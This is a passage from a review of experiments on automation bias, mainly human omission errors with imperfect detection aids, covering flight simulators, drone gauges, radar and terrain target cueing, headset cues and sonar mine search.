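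Recent work has not filled this gap. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how readily cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public followed an artificial intelligence system's incorrect advice. It could not test omission errors, because participants could not correct anything until the system had presented its view, and it left such tests to future research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies of aviation and task monitoring as evidence that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag, but specifies that those systems were not based on AI. For AI, it cites evidence from assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and from highly automated tasks. Conclusions about omission errors therefore still depend heavily on the simulator results, whose limits need careful examination.

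Some of the experiment's limits suggest that it exaggerates the effect. The students were earning course credit and had nothing at stake. They also had to keep a joystick task going the whole time, and in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An analyst who only has to search a single scan might miss fewer events. The events were also brief. A student who looked away from a gauge for ten seconds lost the chance to respond, while an analyst who scrolls past a mine on a sonar scan can scroll back.

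Other features of the experiment point the opposite way. The aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, which gave students far more reason to check it than a good working aid would. The gauges were also always right and easy to read, so a student who checked them had the answer at a glance. Checking an unmarked stretch of sea floor takes effort and often leaves the analyst unsure, which is more reason to skip it.

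Easy-to-read gauges also leave more room for an aid to reduce detection. Unaided students caught 97% of the six test events, so relying on the aid could reduce their detections by almost six. If unaided analysts find only half of the faint targets in an image, an aid that fails to mark those targets can reduce detection by at most that half. A simulator with clear gauges can therefore produce a larger drop than such imagery, even if the analysts neglect unmarked areas as much as the students neglect the gauges.

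With six unannounced events, two of each kind, spread over eight trials, the experiment also could not establish whether students missed more as the hour went on, or whether those who caught an early failure watched more closely afterwards. The researchers used twelve trial orders so that the sequence would not distort the group comparison. This is good practice, but it means that the averages combine students who met their first unannounced event at different points in the session.

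## How reliability, workload and experience change the miss rate

In Skitka's experiment, every student who worked with an aid had the same aid, with the same number of failures, and held a joystick while watching the gauges. To find out when omission errors increase or disappear, an experimenter has to change one of these conditions and keep the others constant.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, varied how consistent the aid was. Forty people flew a desktop flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a low or high level in some conditions and alternated between the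 two every ten minutes in others.

After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. But when watching the systems was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. So the failures were not hard to see, and a reliable routine did not by itself stop people from watching, since the misses appeared only when steering and fuel tasks also needed their attention.

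Frequent failures alone can't explain why the varying routine kept people alert, because a constantly poor routine also fails often. Perhaps people check more when they can't settle on how much watching the routine needs. Merritt and colleagues, summarising the experiment, add that complacency was greatest when reliability was both constant and high. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of automation bias studies, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also found that people made more errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

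These comparisons are between aids, so they do not show how many misses the aid caused. Merritt and colleagues describe another study that varied reliability and included people working by hand. People caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people with no aid.

### Why a better aid can leave people worse at catching its misses

If people check a good aid less than a poor one, improving the aid lowers the catch rate on uncued targets. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The overall catch rate can still rise, because a better aid correctly cues more targets for analysts to accept.

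| | Aid that cues 60 targets | Aid that cues 95 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Uncued targets | 40 | 5 |
| Uncued targets the analyst finds | 32 (80%) | 1.5 (30%) |
| Uncued targets the analyst would find without the aid | 36 | 4.5 |
| Omission errors | 4 | 3 |
| Total found | 92 | 96.5 |

If *h* is the aid's hit rate and *c* is the analyst's catch rate on uncued targets, the share of all targets found is *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*. The catch rate falls from 80% with the poorer aid to 30% with the better one, but the better aid leaves so few targets uncued that the drop hardly matters. Even an analyst who missed all five uncued targets would finish with 95, more than with the poorer aid. The better aid also causes fewer omission errors, although each uncued target is six times as likely to become one.

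As with Skitka's events, the total counts all targets equally. If the five uncued targets are all mines of a new type, the analyst finds that type 30% of the time with the aid and 90% without it.

### Aids that miss and aids that give false alarms

Two aids that make the same number of errors can affect people differently, depending on where the designer sets the alert threshold. A high threshold causes more misses, and a low one causes more false alarms. In theory, misses should make people rely less on the aid's silence, and false alarms should make them comply less with its alerts. If reliance and compliance are separate, each kind of error should affect only one of them.

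At the University of Illinois, Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone through nine mission legs and tracked their eye movements. The pilots navigated to targets and reported on them, searched the ground for small camouflaged objects, and watched a set of gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds, some while the pilot was only following a course and others while the pilot was busy inspecting a target.

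One group had no aid. The other three groups each had an aid that sounded an alert to signal a failure. The researchers told these groups whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. The false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure. The miss-prone aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
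|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures caught, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground objects found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid did worst, but mostly not through omission errors in Skitka's sense. Their aid missed only one failure, so it must have alerted them to most of the failures they missed. During busy periods, they took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about four seconds for pilots with either of the other aids, because the false alarms had made them doubt the alerts.

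The miss-prone aid gives better evidence on omission errors. Pilots using it turned to the gauges within about four seconds of an alert, so the failures they missed were probably mostly ones without an alert. They caught far fewer failures than the unaided pilots, although they looked at the gauges more. Timing probably explains this, because the gaze figures come only from quiet periods and the misses all came in busy ones. These pilots may have watched the gauges closely when they had time and relied on the aid when they did not. With about ten pilots per group and ten failures per pilot, the exact percentages are uncertain.

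The gaze data also suggest that reliance and compliance overlap. The false-alarm-prone aid almost never missed a failure, so pilots using it could have ignored the gauges until an alert sounded, as pilots with the perfect aid largely did. Instead, they looked at the gauges for twice as long as the pilots with the perfect aid, and at least as long as pilots with no aid.

### Testing whether reliance and compliance are separate

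The drone experiments had too few aid errors and measured the other tasks too coarsely to settle the question. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore gave 32 students a steering task that produced a continuous score, along with a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To spot a failure, students had to work out whether the current value was within a stated range of a target, and both numbers changed every 30 seconds. Half of the 80 scored trials contained a failure.

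The false-alarm-prone aid alerted students to all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone aid sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and a green or red flash at the end of each trial showed whether their answer was right.

The test compared steering during the first seconds of a trial, before any failure or alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students had no reason to look at the gauge while it was silent. Their average steering error was nevertheless 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and no more than 131 in the perfect-aid and unaided groups. If false alarms affected only compliance, these students should have steered as well as those with the perfect aid.

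False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. When the miss-prone aid did sound, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Dixon and colleagues caution that the difference between the effects of false alarms and misses does not prove that two separate mental processes are at work.

They offer three possible reasons why false alarms reduce reliance. The extra alerts may be distracting. People may glance at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster, although these students took longer to decide. Or false alarms may be more noticeable than misses and damage trust in the aid as a whole. The Naval Research Laboratory experiment supports the last idea, since twice as many participants caught the aid's false alarm as caught its miss. The visual scanning experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues,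 described earlier, later found the same overlap.

Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures that it missed. Dixon and colleagues give no hit rate for the unaided students, but those students' score on a measure that combines hits and false alarms implies that an unbiased observer with the same score would have caught roughly 93%. The aid therefore seems to have caused few or no omission errors. It was silent in 72 trials, 32 of which contained a failure, so students had good reason to check. Checking also led to more false alarms, as these students reported a failure in 18% of the trials where the aid was correctly silent, compared with 7% for students with the perfect aid.

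This experiment and the one with student pilots represent two extremes of the problem. People can catch almost everything an aid misses when the aid misses often, they know that it does, and they learn the right answer after every trial. A sonar analyst usually has none of these advantages.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In a 2007 synthesis, Wickens and Dixon examined how reliable an aid must be to be useful. They included only experiments that had an unaided comparison and in which people could see all the raw data and knew that the aid could fail. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, then fitted a line relating the scores to reliability, the share of all cases in which the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, below which an aid was more likely to harm performance than to help.

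In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted a minimum standard for Conflict Probe, a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Scores based on statistical significance depend heavily on the number of people tested, so Rein and colleagues measured effect size instead, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the spread of individual scores. They added three studies and dropped seven of the 16 they counted in the synthesis, including the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which lacked a comparable unaided condition.

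Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave the line

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The two estimates are close, but the 95% confidence interval in Rein and colleagues' analysis runs from 39% to 72%, compared with 63% to 77% for the earlier one. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects. And all the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, using very similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. The 70% figure is therefore a rough guide that rests largely on the Illinois experiments.

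It is also a poor guide to omission errors, because a single reliability figure counts correct silences as successes. One aid in the analysis was 95% reliable but had a hit rate of only 40%. In the earlier sonar table, with 20 mines in 1,000 images, a program that never drew a circle would be 98% reliable. Rein and colleagues found that Conflict Probe itself passed the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone, and fell short if they counted none. They tried using the hit rate and the share of alerts that were correct instead, but neither reliably predicted whether an aid helped.

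The analysis also measures overall performance, so it doesn't show whether people caught what the aid missed. It records the article on Skitka's 80 students as a single effect of zero, estimated from incomplete figures. A designer could conclude that the aid did neither good nor harm, although it increased correct responses on most events and caused omission errors on others. An aid with reliability well above 70% can improve overall performance while almost nobody catches its misses.

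### Workload, time pressure and time on task

Of the conditions experimenters have varied, workload has the clearest effect. In the drone simulation, every group, including those with poor aids, caught every failure during quiet periods. Large differences appeared only when pilots were busy. Results were much the same in the 1993 experiment when people had only one task.

The single-task results are encouraging for an analyst who has one feed to search and nothing else to do, but they come from gauges that a person can check at a glance. Searching imagery is itself demanding, and each unmarked region competes with the next cue for the analyst's attention, so having only that one task probably doesn't make the workload low. In the Naval Research Laboratory experiment, participants had three search feeds to watch, and most overlooked the automation's single miss.

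Time pressure turns slow responses into misses, including responses slowed by checking for an aid's errors. The pilots in the drone simulation had 30 seconds to report each failure. When they were busy, unaided pilots took 11.5 seconds on average, while pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 23.3 seconds, partly because they spent about 7.5 seconds after first looking at the gauges deciding whether the alert was true. If failures had lasted only 15 seconds, unaided pilots would still have caught many of them, while pilots who stopped to verify alerts would have missed most.

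Time on task can increase misses even without an aid, because people get worse at watching for rare events as a session goes on. Psychologists often explain this by the draining of a limited mental resource. People with an aid also have time to learn that it seldom fails. In the 1993 experiment, the gap between the constant and varying groups took 20 minutes to appear, which suggests learning, because the two groups were equally tired. But a tired analyst with a trusted aid is subject to both effects. Wohleber et al. (2019) note in *Vigilance and Automation* that controlling several drones differs from standard vigilance tasks because operators have to switch between subtasks with help from automation. They tested time on task and reliability together in a simulation of this kind with 131 participants. Smith and colleagues studied the effect of fatigue on sonar search directly.

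### Experience and expertise

An experienced analyst has usually spent years learning the task and some time learning the aid, and these may have opposite effects on the miss rate. Skill with sonar images makes an uncued mine easier to recognise once the analyst looks at it, but long experience of an aid that rarely fails gives the analyst less reason to look.

Fairly consistent evidence shows that experts also over-rely on automation. Merritt and colleagues cite studies that found complacency in both experts and novices, and the airline pilots who shut down an engine on a false fire alert were professionals using familiar displays. But few studies directly compare experts and novices on the same uncued events, and most experiments recruit students. Of the 12 studies Rein and colleagues analyzed, one tested certified air traffic controllers on conflict detection, while the baggage-screening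 study used volunteers who were not screeners.

For the controllers, false alarms did less harm than the drone experiments would suggest. An aid that detected two thirds of conflicts and gave no false alarms barely changed their performance (*d* = 0.07). An aid that detected every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts improved it moderately (*d* = 0.49). The second aid was also more reliable overall (75% against 67%), so the comparison does not isolate the type of error. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a miss-prone aid is always safer.

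### Surveys of soldiers and the public

Military analysts are a special case of expertise because their training covers both the equipment and the consequences of a mistake. Researchers have begun to test them with surveys, which reach more people than a simulator can. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, France, Japan, China and Russia. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.

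According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance on the system resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and a colleague at West Point gave the same task to 236 of the 529 cadets the course director had invited. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could see every feature they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey respondents. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice,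 the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public managed 52%, close to what guessing would give. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the system's. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the two surveys took place three years apart, while AI was changing rapidly.

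The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. That figure is hard to believe because, based on the study design, the cadets should have seen about 260 easier pictures with correct AI advice, and the researchers count 229 rejections. For all of these to be real rejections, cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer and keep it almost nine times out of ten. The count probably includes many cases where cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

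Even without flaws, this survey would measure only how readily people accept advice. An omission error can occur only when a person can take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is there. In the survey, the aircraft was always in the picture and respondents always had to classify it, so they had nothing to overlook. Some trials offered no advice, but respondents learned that their team could not reach them, so the missing advice gave no information about the aircraft. To measure omission errors, a survey would have to show a series of pictures, most without a target, and have the system flag only some of the targets. It would also need a group who searched the same pictures without the system.

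The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may or may not extend to images the aid leaves unmarked. A recommendation gives a person a specific claim to compare with the picture, whereas checking an unmarked image requires them to decide to look without a prompt.

Merritt and colleagues came closer to this decision by asking 475 online respondents how often they would check an automated system in several hypothetical high-workload situations. Respondents' attitudes towards monitoring predicted their answers moderately well (a correlation of −0.42 with the researchers' measure of complacency). The researchers acknowledge that observing actual checking would provide stronger evidence. Questionnaire answers can differ from behaviour, as when the airline pilots' answers about fire alerts contradicted what they had just done in the simulator.

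## Experiments on target cueing in imagery

In the flight simulators, people always knew where the gauges were. Someone searching terrain or a radar image has to find the target before judging it. An aid that marks the right place removes most of the work, but it can also draw the searcher's attention away from everything it has not marked. Researchers working for the US armed forces have measured both effects with pictures of terrain, radar maps and head-mounted displays.

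### A nuclear device beside a tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, asked eight civilians and eight Army personnel to play the part of Army scouts. Each sat in a small room with pictures of hilly terrain projected on the walls, wearing glasses that imitated a helmet-mounted display, which lays symbols over the wearer's view of the world. Most scenes contained a single target, which could be a tank, a soldier or a land mine. The observer pressed a button on finding it, identified a tank or soldier as friend or enemy, and reported the target's compass direction.

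The display cued every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers. The cue was an arrow that pointed towards the target and changed into a sighting mark once the target came into view. The cue was never wrong. In one trial out of ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, which was never cued and was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. Yeh and colleagues told the observers that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and they made it stand out from the background more than the other targets did.

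Observers found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They reported the nuclear device in 72% of trials when it appeared near an uncued soldier, but in only 53% when it appeared near a cued tank. In one place, Yeh and colleagues call this reduction marginal, but a 19-point gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). If people would have missed 28% of the devices near tanks even without the cueing arrow, the arrow accounts for about two fifths of the misses there.

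That baseline is imperfect because the neighbouring target changed along with the cue. A tank may hold people's attention better than a soldier even without an arrow, and the experiment had no uncued tanks to test this. Only mines appeared both with and without a cue, but the device never appeared near a mine.

Observers could also report only one object per trial, so they reported whichever they found first, and the arrow helped them find the tank sooner. Suppose, for simplicity, that a searcher finds each object at random but at a steady average rate. The 72% then implies that observers found the device 2.6 times as fast as the soldier, and the 53% that they found it 1.1 times as fast as the cued tank. If they found cued tanks a little over twice as fast as soldiers, that difference in speed alone would produce the whole gap, without the arrow narrowing anyone's attention.

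Observers who reported the device did so sooner on tank trials than on soldier trials. This is consistent with a race between finding the device and finding the tank, in which only quick finds of the device were reported. Still, a scout who took the instructions seriously would have looked for a nuclear device before reporting a tank, and on almost half of the tank trials the observers did not. An analyst who can keep looking after marking the first target might do better than these observers, but a soldier who has to respond to the tank at once might not.

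Observers found mines cued by arrows much faster than uncued ones, but no more accurately, since they found the great majority of both. The arrows did not improve performance on a second task, pressing a button whenever a bar on the display passed a mark, although Yeh and colleagues suspect this task was too easy to show a difference. The soldiers and civilians followed the same pattern on most measures, including these.

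### The display and the reliability of the cue

Half of the observers had a world-referenced display, in which the symbols moved as the head turned so that the sighting mark stayed over the tank. The other half had a screen-referenced display, in which the symbols stayed in a fixed place on the visor and the mark showed only that the tank was somewhere in view. Yeh and colleagues expected the world-referenced display to make it easier to attend to the symbols and the terrain together, and so to notice the device.

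There is little evidence that a world-referenced display weakens the pull of a cue. Across all the device trials, the display made no reliable difference (p = 0.40). On soldier trials alone, people with the world-referenced display found the device more often (p = 0.05), but those trials had no cue to compete with the device, so they cannot test this claim. The tank trials showed the same trend, but it was far from significant (p = 0.35). The world-referenced display also made observers less accurate at telling friend from enemy and slower to report a target's direction.

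The reliability of the cue seems to matter more. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were either 100% or 75% reliable. Cueing again helped participants find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000), a doctoral dissertation on the same features, reports the same effect. Participants were better at detecting unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

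Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern with gauges, where people caught more of an automated system's failures when its reliability varied. But an arrow that is sometimes wrong also gives searchers a reason to examine the cued object more carefully, which gives them more time to come across anything else. Either lower trust in the cue or the extra time could therefore produce the improvement.

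Yeh also tested whether more realistic scenery, or steering through the terrain instead of watching it go by, would make people trust the cues more. Neither directly affected trust. More realistic scenes made the targets harder to see, and steering increased workload, which affected how people performed when the cues were unreliable.

### Four boxes on a radar image

There was no evidence that US forces destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. A launcher could drive away within three to five minutes of firing, and the Air Force hoped software could pick out possible launchers in radar images fast enough for a crew to act.

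See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, tested cueing software on real radar images from Air Force flights over Florida. Synthetic aperture radar builds a map-like image of the ground from echoes collected along the aircraft's path. Every image contained a Scud launcher, a truck of similar size and a smaller communications van. Twelve observers, none of whom had used radar operationally, clicked on the object they thought was the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

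Each observer judged 180 images twice, once with four boxes drawn by the software and once without. The software boxed the four spots with the strongest readings, whatever they were. In a third of the images, all four boxes lay on empty terrain. In another third, two boxes marked the launcher and the truck, and in the rest, three boxes marked the three vehicles. Observers could choose an object outside the boxes and could switch the boxes off.

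Overall, observers located the launcher in 79% of images both with and without boxes, and took about five and a half seconds either way. With boxes, their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4. The boxes made more difference when See and colleagues separated the images by what the boxes marked.

| | No boxes | Boxes on terrain only | Boxes on launcher and truck | Boxes on all three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
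| Launcher located, all images | 79% | 71% | 80% | 88% |
| Open ground | 95% | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| Road beside a line of trees | 80% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| Scattered trees and bushes | 63% | 51% | 53% | 82% |
| Time to a correct answer | 5.5 s | 8.3 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Confidence (1 to 6) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

When all the boxes were false alarms, observers located the launcher less often than with no boxes (71% against 79%) and took about 50% longer. Both differences were statistically significant, and See and colleagues concluded that an aid like this is worse than none. But when they converted the percentages into a measure of how well observers could tell the launcher from similar objects, the fall from 1.8 to 1.6 was not significant.

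A larger problem with the comparison is that the "no boxes" column averages all 180 images, whereas each of the other columns covers a different 60. The images in which the software boxed only terrain may also have been unusually hard for people, perhaps because the vehicles reflected the radar weakly. On open ground, however, these images seem to have been unusually easy, since observers located every launcher despite four misleading boxes. See and colleagues built the 180 images from 87 originals and 11 mirror copies, so each of the nine combinations of site and boxing had only about 11 different pictures on average, and a few unusual ones could noticeably shift a percentage.

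See and colleagues had the data for a fairer test, because the observers had also judged the same 60 images without boxes, but their published tables do not include that comparison. If the false boxes lowered scores by eight points, the correct boxes must have raised them by about as much on other images, since the overall scores were equal. If those 60 images were simply harder, the boxes may have made no difference on any of the images. The overall score of 79% is consistent with both explanations, much as the equal hit rates in the sonar study by Smith and colleagues could conceal gains and losses.

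The delay is stronger evidence that the false boxes affected observers. Among the scattered trees, observers took an average of 14.5 seconds to answer correctly when the boxes marked only terrain, compared with 8.6 seconds for all images of that terrain shown without boxes. Observers who blindly followed the boxes would have answered quickly, so these observers probably checked the boxes, doubted them and kept searching, though harder images would also have slowed them.

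See and colleagues regard the added confidence as a benefit because crews need to trust their decisions, but that depends on whether the confidence is deserved. Among the scattered trees, observers who saw boxes on both the launcher and the truck were right 53% of the time, about chance for a choice between the two vehicles. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.3, compared with 3.1 when they had no boxes and were right 63% of the time. Differences between the images may explain part of the gap, but the difficulty of the choice clearly did not alert these observers to the risk of error. Their errors were ones of commission, because the launcher also had a box and the observer accepted the one around the truck.

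Observers performed best when all three vehicles had boxes. See and colleagues suggest that observers trusted software that seemed able to tell vehicles from bushes. The layout of the boxes may also have revealed the launcher. The researchers had told observers that the best sign of a launcher was three bright spots close together, and three neighbouring boxes would have outlined that pattern.

A year later, See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998), in *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, removed the boxes and varied the number of other vehicles. Ten operators decided whether a launcher was present in each of 1,560 simulated images containing up to four cargo trucks. The number of trucks did not affect their hits, false alarms or confidence, although they were slower when there were two or three. Extra vehicles therefore do not necessarily make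 a launcher harder to find. However, the researchers acknowledge that the cargo truck may have looked too different from the launcher to be confusing, whereas the truck in the 1997 images matched the launcher in size, number of axles and engine position.

### How many false boxes cancel the benefit

See and colleagues expected the boxes to help because most earlier studies had found a benefit. They blamed their result on the software, which drew a box around the launcher in only 67% of the images and added three or four false alarms to each.

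One of the studies they reviewed suggests that false alarms alone can cancel the benefit of cueing. In 1986, Jauer and colleagues found that unaided operators designated the right target with a probability of 0.67. The probability was the same with a screening program that produced three false alarms per image, but it rose to 0.90 with one false alarm per image and 0.93 with none. Jauer and colleagues advised designers to aim for at most one false alarm per image.

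Fulkerson's 1980 experiment, also in the review, put the tolerable number somewhat higher. The aid always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false ones. Observers did clearly better than without marks only when there was one false mark, but their results with four were not significantly different from those with one. They found more than four false marks distracting. They also disliked having too few, perhaps because an aid that marks more places seems less likely to have missed a target.

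In another study in the review, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked people to rate the tactical value of 16 simulated aids for infrared images. None scored much above 60 out of 100. The only two that scored above 50 had hit rates of 70% and 90% and at most one false alarm per image. In a second experiment, raising the hit rate changed the ratings, but reducing false alarms further did not.

These limits matter for uncued targets because lowering an aid's threshold to cue more targets also adds false marks. If three false marks per image cancel the benefit, as Jauer and colleagues found, the aid may reach that point while still missing many targets. The number of false marks an analyst can tolerate therefore limits how far lowering the threshold can reduce omission errors.

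Few of these experiments measured omission errors directly. Fulkerson's observers could not make one, because the aid always marked the true target. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) came closer with an aid that marked 90% of the targets in scenes of seven to ten silhouettes. People did better with the aid than without it, whether its false-alarm rate was 10% or 40%. In a follow-up, people were again more accurate with the aid but took about 25% longer to decide. Because these are overall scores, people could have missed more of the unmarked targets with the aid than without it and still scored better.

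### A wrong cue and a missing cue

The radar and terrain experiments both included uncued targets, but the searchers faced different problems because what a person has to notice depends on what the aid has marked instead of the target.

| What the aid marks | What the searcher has to realise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | That there may be something to look for | An uncircled mine on an otherwise empty stretch of sonar scan |
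| One real target, but not another | That the search is not over | The nuclear device near a cued tank |
| Only harmless objects | That the marked objects are wrong, and that the target is elsewhere | The launcher outside four boxes on bushes |

When an aid marks nothing, the searcher gets no prompt, and the most likely failure is an omission error. When it marks one of two targets, the searcher has a correct answer and therefore a reason to stop. When it marks the wrong object, the searcher can examine that object and may discover the mistake. Accepting the wrong mark is a commission error, and the searcher misses the real target as a result. If a study reports one accuracy figure for all these failures, a designer cannot tell from it whether people need to examine the marked objects more carefully or the unmarked areas more often.

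The radar observers also knew that every image contained a launcher, so an observer who rejected all four boxes knew it must be somewhere else. When targets are rare, most boxed images contain only false boxes, and the right response is usually to reject them and move on. The radar experiment could not show how often people would miss a launcher outside the boxes in such images, because observers could not answer that there was none.

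### Arrows in a headset

Helmet displays have become lighter and more capable since the 1990s, and can now keep a cue over an object while the wearer moves around. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search a room containing 48 objects for one they had viewed beforehand. They searched either without help or with one of three cues in the headset: an arrow that always pointed to the object, a small map that showed its position, or a picture of it. The cue was always right for one group and marked the wrong object on 17% of trials for the other.

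The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, both overall and when the cue was correct. But when the cue was wrong, people were more likely to follow the most effective kind of cue without examining the object carefully. Checking was fairly simple in this task, since the searcher only had to compare the marked object with a remembered one. A picture that stays in view makes this comparison easier, which may be an advantage when the software is unreliable.

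Warden and colleagues use a simple model of search that also helps to explain why uncued targets suffer. A person looking through *n* similar objects one at a time will, on average, reach the target about halfway through. The search time is then

*a* + *nT*/2,

where *T* is the time needed to inspect and reject one object, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. With a perfect arrow, the person inspects only the marked object, and the time falls to *a* + *T*. In an earlier experiment by the same group, an arrow halved the search time from 10 to 5 seconds, and Warden and colleagues estimate from it that *a* was 4.6 seconds and *T* 0.29 seconds.

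The whole saving comes from objects that the searcher no longer inspects. If one of those objects is a bomb, an unaided searcher has an even chance of inspecting it before reaching the target, but a searcher who goes straight to the marked object has almost no chance. This is true however alert the searcher is and however sensible it is to trust the arrow. Detection of the nuclear device fell from 72% to 53%, much less than the model predicts, presumably because the observers were also looking for the device and it stood close to the tank.

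In this model, people find an unexpected object only if they pass it on the way to something else. An organisation that wants them to find both expected and unexpected objects has to make the search for unexpected ones a separate task with its own time. The model leaves out peripheral vision and objects conspicuous enough to catch the eye, so it suits camouflaged targets better than obvious ones.

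### Headsets, handheld screens and soldiers on foot

A cue in the line of sight lets soldiers see it without looking down at a screen, but it covers part of what they are trying to see. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) describes two experiments on this trade-off, which compared a helmet-mounted display with a handheld one and varied how precisely the cue located the target.

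Warden and colleagues describe an experiment by Yeh's group in which soldiers received cues that were 85% reliable, either on a handheld screen or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more than the handheld cue when it was right, but did more harm when it marked something that was not a target. Headset cueing also made soldiers less likely to detect other high-priority threats that were uncued. Following a wrong arrow means the soldier failed to check the marked object, but a soldier can miss an uncued threat even after checking the marked object properly.

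Research on head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, leaves unclear whether symbols aligned with the outside world reduce or worsen this second drawback. In 1998, Yeh and colleagues cited a study by Wickens and Long in which the display no longer impaired detection of unexpected events when it used such symbols. Warden and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis, which found that aligned symbols generally helped but had a particular drawback for events in the outside world that the display did not show. The world-referenced display's small advantage in the nuclear device experiment, significant only on soldier trials, does little to resolve the disagreement.

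Software could also highlight people for soldiers on foot. It would probably help most at night, when people are hard to see, because an aid can help more when its users would otherwise miss many targets. Similarly, correct boxes appeared to help the radar observers most among trees and bushes.

Such software might highlight hostile figures more readily than friendly ones, a complication the tank and launcher experiments did not have. Soldiers who learned that it mostly highlights enemies might mistake an enemy without a highlight for a friend. An experiment that scores only detection would record this error as a success, because the soldiers saw the target.

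## Experiments with sonar operators

The observers in the radar experiment knew that every image contained a launcher, but a naval analyst searching for mines usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. On a sonar scan, a mine tends to appear as a bright patch with a shadow behind it, but so do many rocks, tyres and fish traps.

Operators also launch and monitor the underwater vehicles that collect the scans, so they may have been awake for many hours before they see the first image. In the experiment cited earlier, Smith and colleagues at the US Naval Health Research Center tested how well operators work with an aid after being awake that long.

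### A day and a night awake

Smith and colleagues recruited 41 active-duty service members trained in this kind of search and excluded five because they could not confirm that these participants had stayed awake throughout. They inserted artificial targets of three types into real sonar data from practice missions. Each scan contained ten targets, including five of a "primary" type that the researchers announced at the start of the session, as on real missions. The aid searched only for the primary type, and the hit rate counts only those five targets. Participants clicked on each circle to accept or reject it. They also drew a box around every object they reported, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

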